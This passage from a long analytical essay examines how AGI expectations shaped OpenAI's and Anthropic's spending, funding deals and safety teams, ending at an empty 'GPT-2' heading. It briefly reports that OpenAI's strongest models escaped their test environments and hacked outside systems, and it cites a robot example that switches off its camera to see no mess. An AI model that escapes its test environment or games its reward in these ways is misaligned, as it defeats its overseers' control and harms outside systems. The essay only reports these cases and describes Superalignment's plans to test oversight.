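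He forecast that hardware for neural networks would become ten times faster each year for the next four to five years. Neural networks are easy to split across many chips, and manufacturers were building chips to suit them. Tenfold yearly growth would make hardware 10,000 times faster after four years and 100,000 times faster after five. A ten-day run in 2021 would do work that would have taken 274 years on 2017 hardware.

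Sutskever argued in an email for buying hardware because, in as little as four years, a lab with the right algorithm might run an experiment overnight with "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He allowed another two to four years for finding the algorithm, so he expected AGI between about 2023 and 2025. Joshua Achiam later testified that OpenAI's staff saw the same possibility, a system left running overnight, as a reason for caution.

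He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million for running it over the next year. He thought spending would have to grow exponentially after that, but that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion in hardware. He estimated that Google Brain alone had around 100,000 GPUs, so he thought OpenAI also needed "an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a start-up's chip design.

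Sutskever's four requirements for building "safe AGI" were the best results each year, more GPUs, more staff and the hardware advantage. None of them was safety research. This is strong evidence that belief in a short timeline led directly to a plan to outspend rivals, although he was writing to a donor and had reason to stress what money could buy.

Sutskever's argument is weakest where it moves from hardware to algorithms. He admitted that several key ideas were missing, such as how a system could use what it knew about one thing to learn another, or adapt to situations it had never trained on. He expected researchers to find these ideas once they had enough hardware, because that had happened before, but he was generalising from about five years of successes. He also wrongly predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial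 examples, inputs altered to fool a neural network, by the end of August. He was right about the part of the argument investors had to believe, that much larger experiments would produce much better models.

### Compute trends and scaling laws

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published in May 2018, offered figures in support of the belief that general intelligence was near. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

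A doubling every 3.4 months is a factor of about 11.5 a year, or nearly 18,000 over four years, which is close to Sutskever's 10,000. But he was forecasting how fast hardware would improve, whereas OpenAI was measuring the compute that labs used, which also grows when a lab buys more chips. If the compute available per dollar only doubles every two years, it grows fourfold in four years, and the rest of the increase has to come from spending. A training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would then be followed by one costing about $4.4 billion in 2022.

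Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked what would follow if it continued. It slowed, and over the whole decade to 2022 the doubling time was closer to six months, which gives an increase of a few hundred times over four years. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the chart behind the estimate, also covered only selected, well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, so it reflected the biggest spenders rather than the needs of AI research in general.

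OpenAI said the chart was a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018. This was a cautious conclusion, but the chart also showed rivals and investors that the leading results came from the largest computers.

The scaling laws of January 2020 made the case much stronger. Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With enough data and a model of the right size, loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

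L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

The curve was predictable, which may have kept such poor returns from putting investors off. A lab could train small models cheaply, extend the curve, and estimate how well a very expensive model would predict text before paying for it. Sutskever's colleagues now had measurements across many orders of magnitude, where he had relied on the history of the field. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2.

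The formula does not specify when AGI would arrive or at what level of loss. Someone could accept every measurement and still expect models to become excellent at predicting text but remain poor at planning a week's work. The scaling laws were therefore good evidence that more spending would bring better models, but only indirect evidence that AGI was near. Four of the researchers who published them co-founded Anthropic a year later.

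### OpenAI's money and the end of the AGI clause

In September 2016, Sam Altman sent Musk the terms of OpenAI's first big computing deal, under which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing for $10 million. A requirement to promote Microsoft's products disgusted Musk, and Altman got it removed. The founders had originally wanted only donated spare capacity, which suggests that they did not yet think computing power would decide who built AGI.

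In December 2018, Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, which means the lab had been renting machines from the rival it was set up to beat. Nine days later, Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google at 0% and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Altman later told Musk that he had seen no other way to raise the capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". He said the structure also let the board cancel all equity if safety required it.

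Capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment hardly matters in an ordinary business, because almost no investment does that well. People would bother to write such a cap only if they took the possibility of enormous profits seriously. Sceptical investors gave up almost nothing by accepting it, because they doubted that returns would ever get that high.

Two months later an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. He said the company had no idea, and that it had made investors "a soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, sees no reason to doubt that Altman meant it. He argues that investors could accept such an answer because a decade of very low interest rates had accustomed them to betting on companies with grand stories, such as Uber and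 WeWork. Low interest rates may therefore explain much of why the founders got the money that their belief in AGI led them to seek.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI explained that the obvious way to pay for computing was to build a product, but "that would mean changing our focus". It would instead license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement through its later versions:

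| Date | Test for AGI | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | only the general definition in OpenAI's Charter | rights cover only technology from before AGI |
| 2023 agreement | systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | rights end when OpenAI meets the test |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | exclusive rights end at AGI; rights to research methods end then or after 2030, whichever comes first |
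| April 2026 | none | a non-exclusive licence through 2032, whatever happens |

Under the 2019 version, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain from disputing the declaration. The profit test protected Microsoft because OpenAI could not end Microsoft's access to the technology until it was able to generate very large returns for its early backers. Fletcher and Vu Khan point out that such a threshold can change both companies' incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward delay and vague definitions.

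Like the contract that DeepMind's founders got from Google, the original clause is better evidence of the seller's belief in AGI than of the buyer's. The later changes are harder to interpret. Perhaps the companies replaced the clause because AGI seemed close enough for an undefined term to become dangerous. But there was also a plain commercial reason for the timing in 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, that OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips, and that Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal. OpenAI needed more than one supplier, and Microsoft's exclusive licence, which lasted until AGI, was an obstacle to that.

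The October 2025 restructuring also replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit foundation about 26% of the company. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Altman had written in a letter to staff that May that a cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many.

The change could help or hurt the foundation, depending on how valuable AI becomes. Suppose, hypothetically, that the old caps totaled $500 billion. If the company earned $400 billion for its owners, the foundation would have received nothing under the caps and would now get $104 billion as a shareholder. If it earned $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9.5 trillion under the caps and would now get $2.6 trillion. The founders had designed the cap for the second kind of outcome. OpenAI gave up most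 of the public's claim on a spectacular success in the same years that its leaders came to expect one soon, and in return it became much easier to invest in. This fits the self-interest reading better than the caution reading, although the foundation's stake is worth far more to it than caps that profits never reached.

### Anthropic's case for the frontier, and its cost

Anthropic's founders argued in 2023 that safety researchers must work on the most advanced models, because the worst problems might appear only in those models. A company that follows this argument doesn't control its own budget, because whenever a rival trains a model that costs ten times as much, staying at the frontier costs ten times as much too. No charity could keep paying for that, so Anthropic needed customers, and serving them took still more compute.

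Anthropic's founders began with investors who shared their worries. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both large donors to AI safety work, backed the first round of $124 million in 2021. In 2023, a pitch to a wider group of investors leaked to the press. In it, Anthropic said that the companies training the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The company was thus using the premise of the race reading to raise money in the same year it published its safety argument.

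Mowshowitz calculates that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, more than a thousand times its first round, and still had $131 billion on hand. Some of the largest investors were also suppliers. Fortune (2026) valued Amazon's stake at about $74 billion on paper and reported that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade. Amazon therefore gains from Anthropic's growth as both an investor and a supplier, which gives it reason to want the deal whatever it believes about AGI.

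Anthropic had about $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is roughly 90 times what Sutskever once thought all the hardware for AGI would cost.

Some of this is ordinary purchasing, since long contracts are cheaper for a company that is sure it will need the compute. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed compute bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. The loss also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

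When Anthropic announced a funding round earlier in 2026, it explained its spending on compute by saying it wanted to expand "at the pace our customers need". In 2023 its stated reason had been safety research. Both reasons can be true, and investors naturally hear more about customers. But a company that buys compute mainly to serve customers would keep buying it even if safety researchers no longer needed larger models.

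### The charge of acceleration

Critics within the AI safety movement accuse Anthropic's founders of hastening the technology they feared, starting before they founded the company. At OpenAI, Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he and his colleagues published the scaling laws where competitors could read them. The critics say that anyone who wanted more time for safety research had no reason to tell the industry that buying more compute improves models.

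Even safety research could have this effect. In 2017 Amodei, Shane Legg and others published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. They saw it as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which was good enough to start an AI boom.

Merchant's account of Google gives the charge some support. Google was the company best placed to start a race. It had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT, and was years ahead on language models. It held back from releasing a chatbot like ChatGPT for reasons that had little to do with AGI, including fear of public anxiety and bad press. OpenAI, founded by people who feared Google, released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. When it became popular, Google declared a "code red" and raced to catch up.

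The founders' defenders reply that somebody would have scaled up language models anyway, since the chips were on sale and the main ideas were public. They also argue that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the leading labs will contain only people who don't worry. They think having careful people in charge when it matters is worth losing a year or two. Investors who fear AI have similarly argued that refusing to invest would not stop famous founders, who can easily find money elsewhere, while a cautious investor can spend the returns on safety. Others in the same circles declined to invest because they did not want to signal approval or give themselves a reason to think well of the company.

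This defence depends on how much time the world lost because of the founders and how much safer they made the leading labs. Nobody has measured either. Google's hesitation suggests that the lost time could be years. The effect on safety is harder to estimate because it is impossible to observe how frontier AI would have developed without OpenAI or Anthropic.

Another defence of continued scaling is that it avoids a "hardware overhang". If labs hold back while chips keep improving, somebody may later train a much more powerful model in a single jump. At Sutskever's rate of tenfold a year, a four-year pause would allow a 10,000-fold jump, whereas steady scaling would let people see each danger as it came. The worry is reasonable, but the labs add to the overhang themselves, because their orders are part of the reason manufacturers build so many faster chips. Altman later looked for investors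 to pay for new chip factories, which would increase the supply further.

### How much customers explain

Before 2019, OpenAI had no revenue and no plan for any, so customer demand can't explain why it wanted thousands of GPUs. Demand does explain much of the industry's spending after ChatGPT. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of it came from charging customers by the amount of text and other data the models process. Even a manager who didn't expect AGI soon would buy compute to meet that demand and pay extra to get it quickly, as Anthropic did.

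Merchant argues that the AGI story created some of the demand by helping to sell AI to companies that hoped for full automation. That was a good explanation in 2024, when much of the spending was experimental. It fits the later figures less well, since customers who pay by use can stop as soon as they find a model unhelpful, and in 2026 they were using far more.

The long commitments are a better test of what the founders expect. Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate to cover $895 billion. The sum looks less like a bet on AGI if the payments are spread over time. Over ten years they would average about $90 billion a year, against annualised revenue of $68 billion, and one more quarter of 47% growth would take revenue past $90 billion. An executive who expected AI to keep improving and attracting customers could sign these contracts without expecting a machine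 that does most human intellectual work.

Somebody who expected progress to stop in 2027 could not justify this spending on computing power. Prices for AI models were already falling, and Nolan reports that cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A company whose models stopped improving would soon have to sell them for little more than the cost of running them. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's plan relies on AI that helps build better AI, which is much closer to a belief in AGI than to a sales forecast.

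It would be easier to tell how much of a lab's spending on compute is for pursuing AGI and how much is for ordinary business if each lab reported how much compute it uses to serve customers and how much to train new models. A company that expected no further progress would still need compute to serve customers but could cut most of its training. The measure would be imperfect, because even a lab with no interest in AGI must train new models when its competitors do.

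## How safety teams were formed, funded and dissolved

A lab's leaders also decide how much compute goes to safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to solving the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and set a deadline of four years. This is the clearest case of an AI company basing a safety budget on how soon it expected such AI. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the plan ten months later. Another group of safety researchers had already left to found Anthropic, and OpenAI later broke up other teams.

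### The first safety groups

DeepMind had trouble hiring safety researchers early on, and this was likely to continue until the subject became respectable. Dario Amodei helped make it so in 2016, while he was at Google, by writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five other researchers, including Chris Olah, a colleague who later co-founded Anthropic with him.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focused on how an ordinary learning machine, such as a cleaning robot, could go wrong, rather than on superintelligence. The robot might knock over a vase because its designers hadn't specified that it should avoid breaking things. It might switch off its camera because they rewarded it for seeing no mess. It might also try out a wet mop on an electrical socket.

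In a conversation between its founders that Anthropic published, Amodei says people had usually discussed AI safety in a very abstract way. Another founder remembers "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as partly a political project, which was meant to have credible authors from several institutions. He talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for it. He thinks the paper's list of problems hasn't held up very well, but that it persuaded researchers there was something real to worry about. Shane Legg had said in 2011 that the main obstacle to safety work was cultural, and the paper was a deliberate attempt to remove that obstacle.

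Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and started a safety team there. The method for learning from human preferences that he published with Legg and others in 2017 was joint work by OpenAI and DeepMind. Another author was Jan Leike, who was then at DeepMind. The authors worried that nobody can write down exactly what an AI should do, and that a powerful system would pursue whatever faulty goal its designers had written. Their method replaces the written goal with people's judgements:

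1. The AI attempts a task. A person watches two short clips of its attempts and picks the better one.
2. A second network learns to score clips in a way that predicts these choices. If two clips score *a* and *b*, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). A lead of two points means a probability of 88%.
3. The AI trains to earn higher scores and produces new clips for people to compare.

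With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learnt to do a backflip, which is very hard to specify in code. Such work had practical uses, including training ChatGPT. Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that AGI safety researchers also developed some of the most effective ways to stop chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons.

The safety team at OpenAI also worked on scaling. Anthropic's founders, who describe safety and scaling as intertwined, say the team did this partly because forecasts of AI progress would make people take safety seriously, and partly because early language models weren't smart enough to learn from human feedback. A count of OpenAI's safety staff in 2019 would therefore include people who were building the models that started the AI race.

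### Why Amodei and his colleagues left

At the end of 2020, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with nearly a dozen colleagues. The company lost the founder of its safety team and several of the people behind GPT-3.

Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes a press report that traced Anthropic's split from OpenAI to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from 2024, Amodei denies that he left because of the Microsoft deal or a dislike of commercialisation. He had helped to build and sell GPT-3. He objected to how OpenAI handled commercialisation, and he wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". The suspicion that OpenAI used safety this way had some basis, since Greg Brockman had told Elon Musk in 2018 that the moral high ground was "our biggest tool".

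Amodei put it differently in Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026). He said there had been real disagreements over safety, but that these alone would not have made him leave, since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to be honest or to hold the values they professed.

Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* gives a more personal account, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Some of the quarrels were about AGI. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling it to governments and, when Amodei asked which ones, named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered quitting. Their dispute over buyers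 suggests that both men took the prospect of AGI seriously.

Other quarrels could have happened at any company. Dario Amodei wanted Brockman kept away from the language models. He was angry when he learnt that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, and he felt Altman underplayed his work. In 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and said another executive had told him. Daniela Amodei called in that executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about.

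When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. He also wrote a memo distinguishing companies that do good by selling products from "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. That mix would be hard for Anthropic to keep now that its revenue is $17 billion a quarter.

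These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone who expects AGI soon has an unusually strong reason to care whether his chief executive is honest. Ilya Sutskever and Brockman had that reason in 2017, when they questioned Altman's motives. But Amodei also benefits if people believe he left mainly on principle. Hagey reports that Anthropic internally calls its brand strategy the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Amodei's admission that disagreements over safety were not enough to make him leave is more convincing because it goes against that interest. The split partly supports the view that expecting AGI soon makes people more cautious, but Amodei might well have stayed at an OpenAI that moved just as fast if people he trusted had run it.

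### What OpenAI promised the Superalignment team

Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and became its head of alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend. In July 2023 he and Sutskever took charge of a new team called Superalignment.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it believed superintelligence could arrive "this decade" and might lead to human extinction. It also said it had no way of controlling such a system. Existing methods, including learning from human preferences, depend on people judging an AI's work, and people can't reliably judge work that is far beyond their own abilities.

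OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level AI that could do alignment research, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. The team would first have to make sure this automated researcher was trustworthy. It planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the network. It would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to check that its tests caught them.

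Under the safety plan, OpenAI would need something close to AGI before it could solve the problem of controlling the systems that came after it, so the plan gave the company a reason to keep advancing. A supporter could defend this by arguing that rivals would build human-level AI anyway, and that somebody should be ready to use it for safety research.

In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the team's deadline as mid-2027. That would leave more than two years if superintelligence arrived at the very end of the decade, but possibly no time if it came early. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced researchers in machine learning and safety. If the team fell short, OpenAI hoped the findings would help people "plan appropriately", but the company did not promise to stop building more powerful models.

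OpenAI's pledge of compute was less generous than it sounded. It covered 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date", to be used over four years, so the amount would not grow as the company did. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, used 100 in the first year, and then tripled its use every year. It would use 4,000 units over the four years, and the pledged 20 units would be 0.5% of that total. Even if OpenAI had meant 20 units every year, the share would be only 2%.

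OpenAI also did not specify which teams would get the compute. It dedicated the 20% to the problem of aligning superintelligence and called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but it expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work toward the 20% too.

### What the team reportedly got

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more before the next one could ask for "flex" compute. According to these sources, leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to requests for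 comment.

One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team. Spending late could have made sense, because the plan needed vast amounts of compute only after the automated researcher existed. But if OpenAI meant to spend late, it could have told the team.

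In December 2023 the team published research in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. A source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had held back more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors dismissed Altman, who then returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its compute. A sixth source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, OpenAI was slow to honour its promise even while a co-founder led the team. The other five accounts imply that the team's compute depended heavily on Sutskever's position.

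Another, less damning explanation is that processors were scarce in 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT's customers needed a lot of them, and OpenAI must have turned down other researchers too. One would need to know how often it did so to tell whether it treated safety worse than other research.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the about 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune (2024) also reported that he advised OpenAI's staff, on leaving, to "learn to feel the AGI."

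Leike thought his former colleagues would be more careful if they felt more strongly that AGI was coming. If he was right, part of the trouble at OpenAI was that many people said they believed in AGI but didn't let that belief affect their work. Brockman and Sutskever had admitted in 2017 to doing this themselves.

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. If AGI is only a few years away and will grow out of today's models, testing those models is also AGI safety work. It is harder to explain why OpenAI had promised something different ten months earlier.

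OpenAI's practice changed when particular people lost power and left. The leaders' timelines don't explain the change, because the chief executive's forecast remained short. Four months after OpenAI dissolved the team, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. This evidence supports the selection reading.

### The teams that followed

OpenAI also had an AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, which advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024 as Brundage left. Quartz reported that the team's economists moved under OpenAI's chief economist and that other members went to different teams. Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he wanted to work on AI policy at a nonprofit. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left soon afterwards because she could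 no longer see a place for her kind of policy research.

A month earlier, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, the researcher who had stood up to Musk in 2018. Its job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members elsewhere and made Achiam chief futurist. He left OpenAI that August, three months after he testified in its defence.

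OpenAI's Preparedness team tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

| Team | Formed | Reported size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | about 25 at the end | dissolved May 2024; staff reassigned |
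| AGI Readiness | by 2024 | not public | disbanded October 2024; staff reassigned |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | 7 | disbanded early 2026; staff reassigned |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | not public | reportedly disbanded July 2026; OpenAI denies it |

In a July 2026 memo, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Johannes Heidecke, who had been head of safety systems for two years, left, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily.

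Merging safety with research can help both. Safety staff may see new models earlier and have a stronger claim on processors than Superalignment had. But the same executive is now responsible for both making models more capable and finding reasons to hold them back. Independent safety units, which the IAEA's advisers recommended, would avoid this conflict.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists two more safety and ethics leaders who left that summer: Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. It also cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's strongest models were in a messy reorganisation when it emerged that those models had escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. But executives outside safety were also leaving, including the heads of revenue and applications, and one insider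 called the exits a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be reason enough to change managers.

### Thirty people, sixteen people, two hundred people

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who complained of a chilling effect on publishing, gave the best-known estimate of departures. He told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He thought those who left had each given up independently. OpenAI did not give its own figure, but said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

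In May 2026 Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. KTVU reported that this figure covered several teams, including those that build guardrails, test for dangerous capabilities, write rules for the models' behaviour and investigate misuse. Kolter also said he had not seen the company put profit ahead of safety.

Kokotajlo's 16 and Kolter's 200 cover different groups, so they don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on controlling future AGI, while many of Kolter's 200 protect the users of current products. Kokotajlo's starting figure of 30 is also uncertain. If Superalignment still had 25 members after its leaders left, a total of 30 leaves very few people for everything else. Kolter was also a defence witness with a duty to the company, while Kokotajlo had left in protest.

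OpenAI as a whole also grew. Thirty people would have been about 4% of the 770 employees it had in November 2023. If it had 5,000 employees by the time Kolter testified, 200 people would also be 4%. A lab can hire many more safety staff without giving safety a larger share of its effort.

Headcounts are an even worse measure of influence. The Superalignment team had a famous leader, a public promise and a deadline, but still had trouble getting processors. One person who can delay a launch may have more influence than 50 who can only write reports about it. Headcounts can also easily leave out informal influence. Fortune (2024) reported that Murati often had to settle arguments between OpenAI's safety researchers and its commercial staff, but no count of safety employees would have included her.

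People who leave a company may object to its conduct, but they may also want to start a business or accept a rival's offer. Showing that safety staff were unusually unhappy would require comparing their rate of leaving with that of other researchers. A departure from one lab can also strengthen another. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and resumed similar work there. Kokotajlo said that some Superalignment members had found similar projects on other teams at OpenAI.

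For years, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that departing staff stood to lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. A quiet resignation before May 2024 is therefore not evidence that the person was satisfied.

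When doubters leave a company, its average opinion shifts even if nobody changes their mind. Kokotajlo pointed out that the majority's opinion and everyone's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view, so it was unsurprising that each lab decided humanity would be best off if it won the race.

### Safety staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind kept and enlarged its AGI safety team. In August 2024, the team's leaders wrote that it had grown by 39% in the previous year and by another 37% so far that year, so it had nearly doubled. The team was part of a larger safety organisation under Anca Dragan, which included people who trained Google's Gemini models to behave safely. Legg was the team's executive sponsor. In 2025, Dragan and colleagues described an AGI safety council, led by Legg, that recommends precautions.

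This arrangement gives the team the backing of Legg, who has expected AGI by about 2028 for well over a decade. Like Superalignment, it depends on a founder's standing, although Sutskever left and Legg has stayed. The council can make recommendations, which is a much weaker power than a veto.

Anthropic divides its safety work among several research teams, including Evan Hubinger's group on alignment science. In 2024 the company put Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist and a co-founder, in charge of overseeing compliance with its safety framework. Amodei told Fridman that the framework had forced the company to include safety in its product planning, and that he wanted all of its nearly 1,000 employees to see the framework as one of the highest priorities, if not the highest.

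Kaplan has the standing that the Superalignment team lost when Sutskever left. But he has a conflict of interest much like Glaese's at OpenAI, since he leads the research whose risks he must judge. People who object to the merger at OpenAI should also have some doubts about Anthropic's arrangement. A safety chief with no stake in research would be more independent, but perhaps easier to ignore.

### The resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026

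Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 for reasons similar to the trust and safety concerns that had led its founders to leave their previous employer. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) quoted him as calling OpenAI's culture "broken". The company replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

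On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

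A dismissal is usually better evidence about a company than a resignation, because the company made the choice. But OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about the facts, and the messages that might settle the dispute are confidential. A lab that expects its models to be dangerous has good reason to guard information about them, and equally good reason to let safety researchers speak frankly to outside evaluators, who can't judge a model's dangers if the people who know most about it are afraid to talk. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, since colleagues who don't know exactly which rule the three broke may decide it is safer to say less.

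## What the labs told the public about risk

Lab leaders have talked publicly about danger for years, though some safety researchers may now think it wiser to say less. The leaders' testimony and essays are weaker evidence of what they believed than their private messages, because they knew regulators and investors would read their public statements. Those statements are more useful when compared with what the same people said privately or to other audiences.

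### OpenAI before Congress

OpenAI testified to Congress twice in 2018, ten weeks apart, and described quite different dangers. On 18 April, Jack Clark, then its strategy and communications director, warned a House subcommittee on information technology about faked videos of politicians, better hacking tools and cleaning robots that somebody might convert to deliver bombs (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He asked for ethical norms among developers, more funded PhD places and better government measurement of AI. He raised AGI only by attaching OpenAI's newly published Charter.

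On 26 June 2018, OpenAI's Greg Brockman made AGI the main subject of his testimony to the House Science Committee. The committee's *Hearing Charter* (2018) had included the difference between narrow and general AI in the hearing's purpose. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he told the members that AGI might arrive "sooner than is commonly believed". He cited OpenAI's figures on the growth of training compute and said the company was tracking more than 45 start-ups building AI hardware. He expected compute to keep growing substantially for at least five more years. He said OpenAI did not yet know whether that would be enough for AGI, and that it seemed unwise to be too confident either way.

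Brockman warned that AGI might change the world so fast that people ended up in a bad situation before they realized where the changes were leading, and that a military arms race might push countries to "gamble with safety". He recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution". He asked for more measurement of AI progress and for groundwork on international coordination, but not for any rule that would bind OpenAI.

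Five months before his testimony to Congress, Brockman had written in an email to Elon Musk about everyone dying, and about persuading potential investors that AGI might come within ten years. He mentioned neither the deaths nor the ten-year timeline to Congress. The self-interest reading predicts that a company would give funders a short timeline and legislators a vaguer one. But the difference was modest, because Brockman presented early AGI as a possibility both times. A company that wanted to frighten people for publicity would have mentioned extinction to Congress, so the testimony also counts against the idea that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger in 2018.

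### GPT-2

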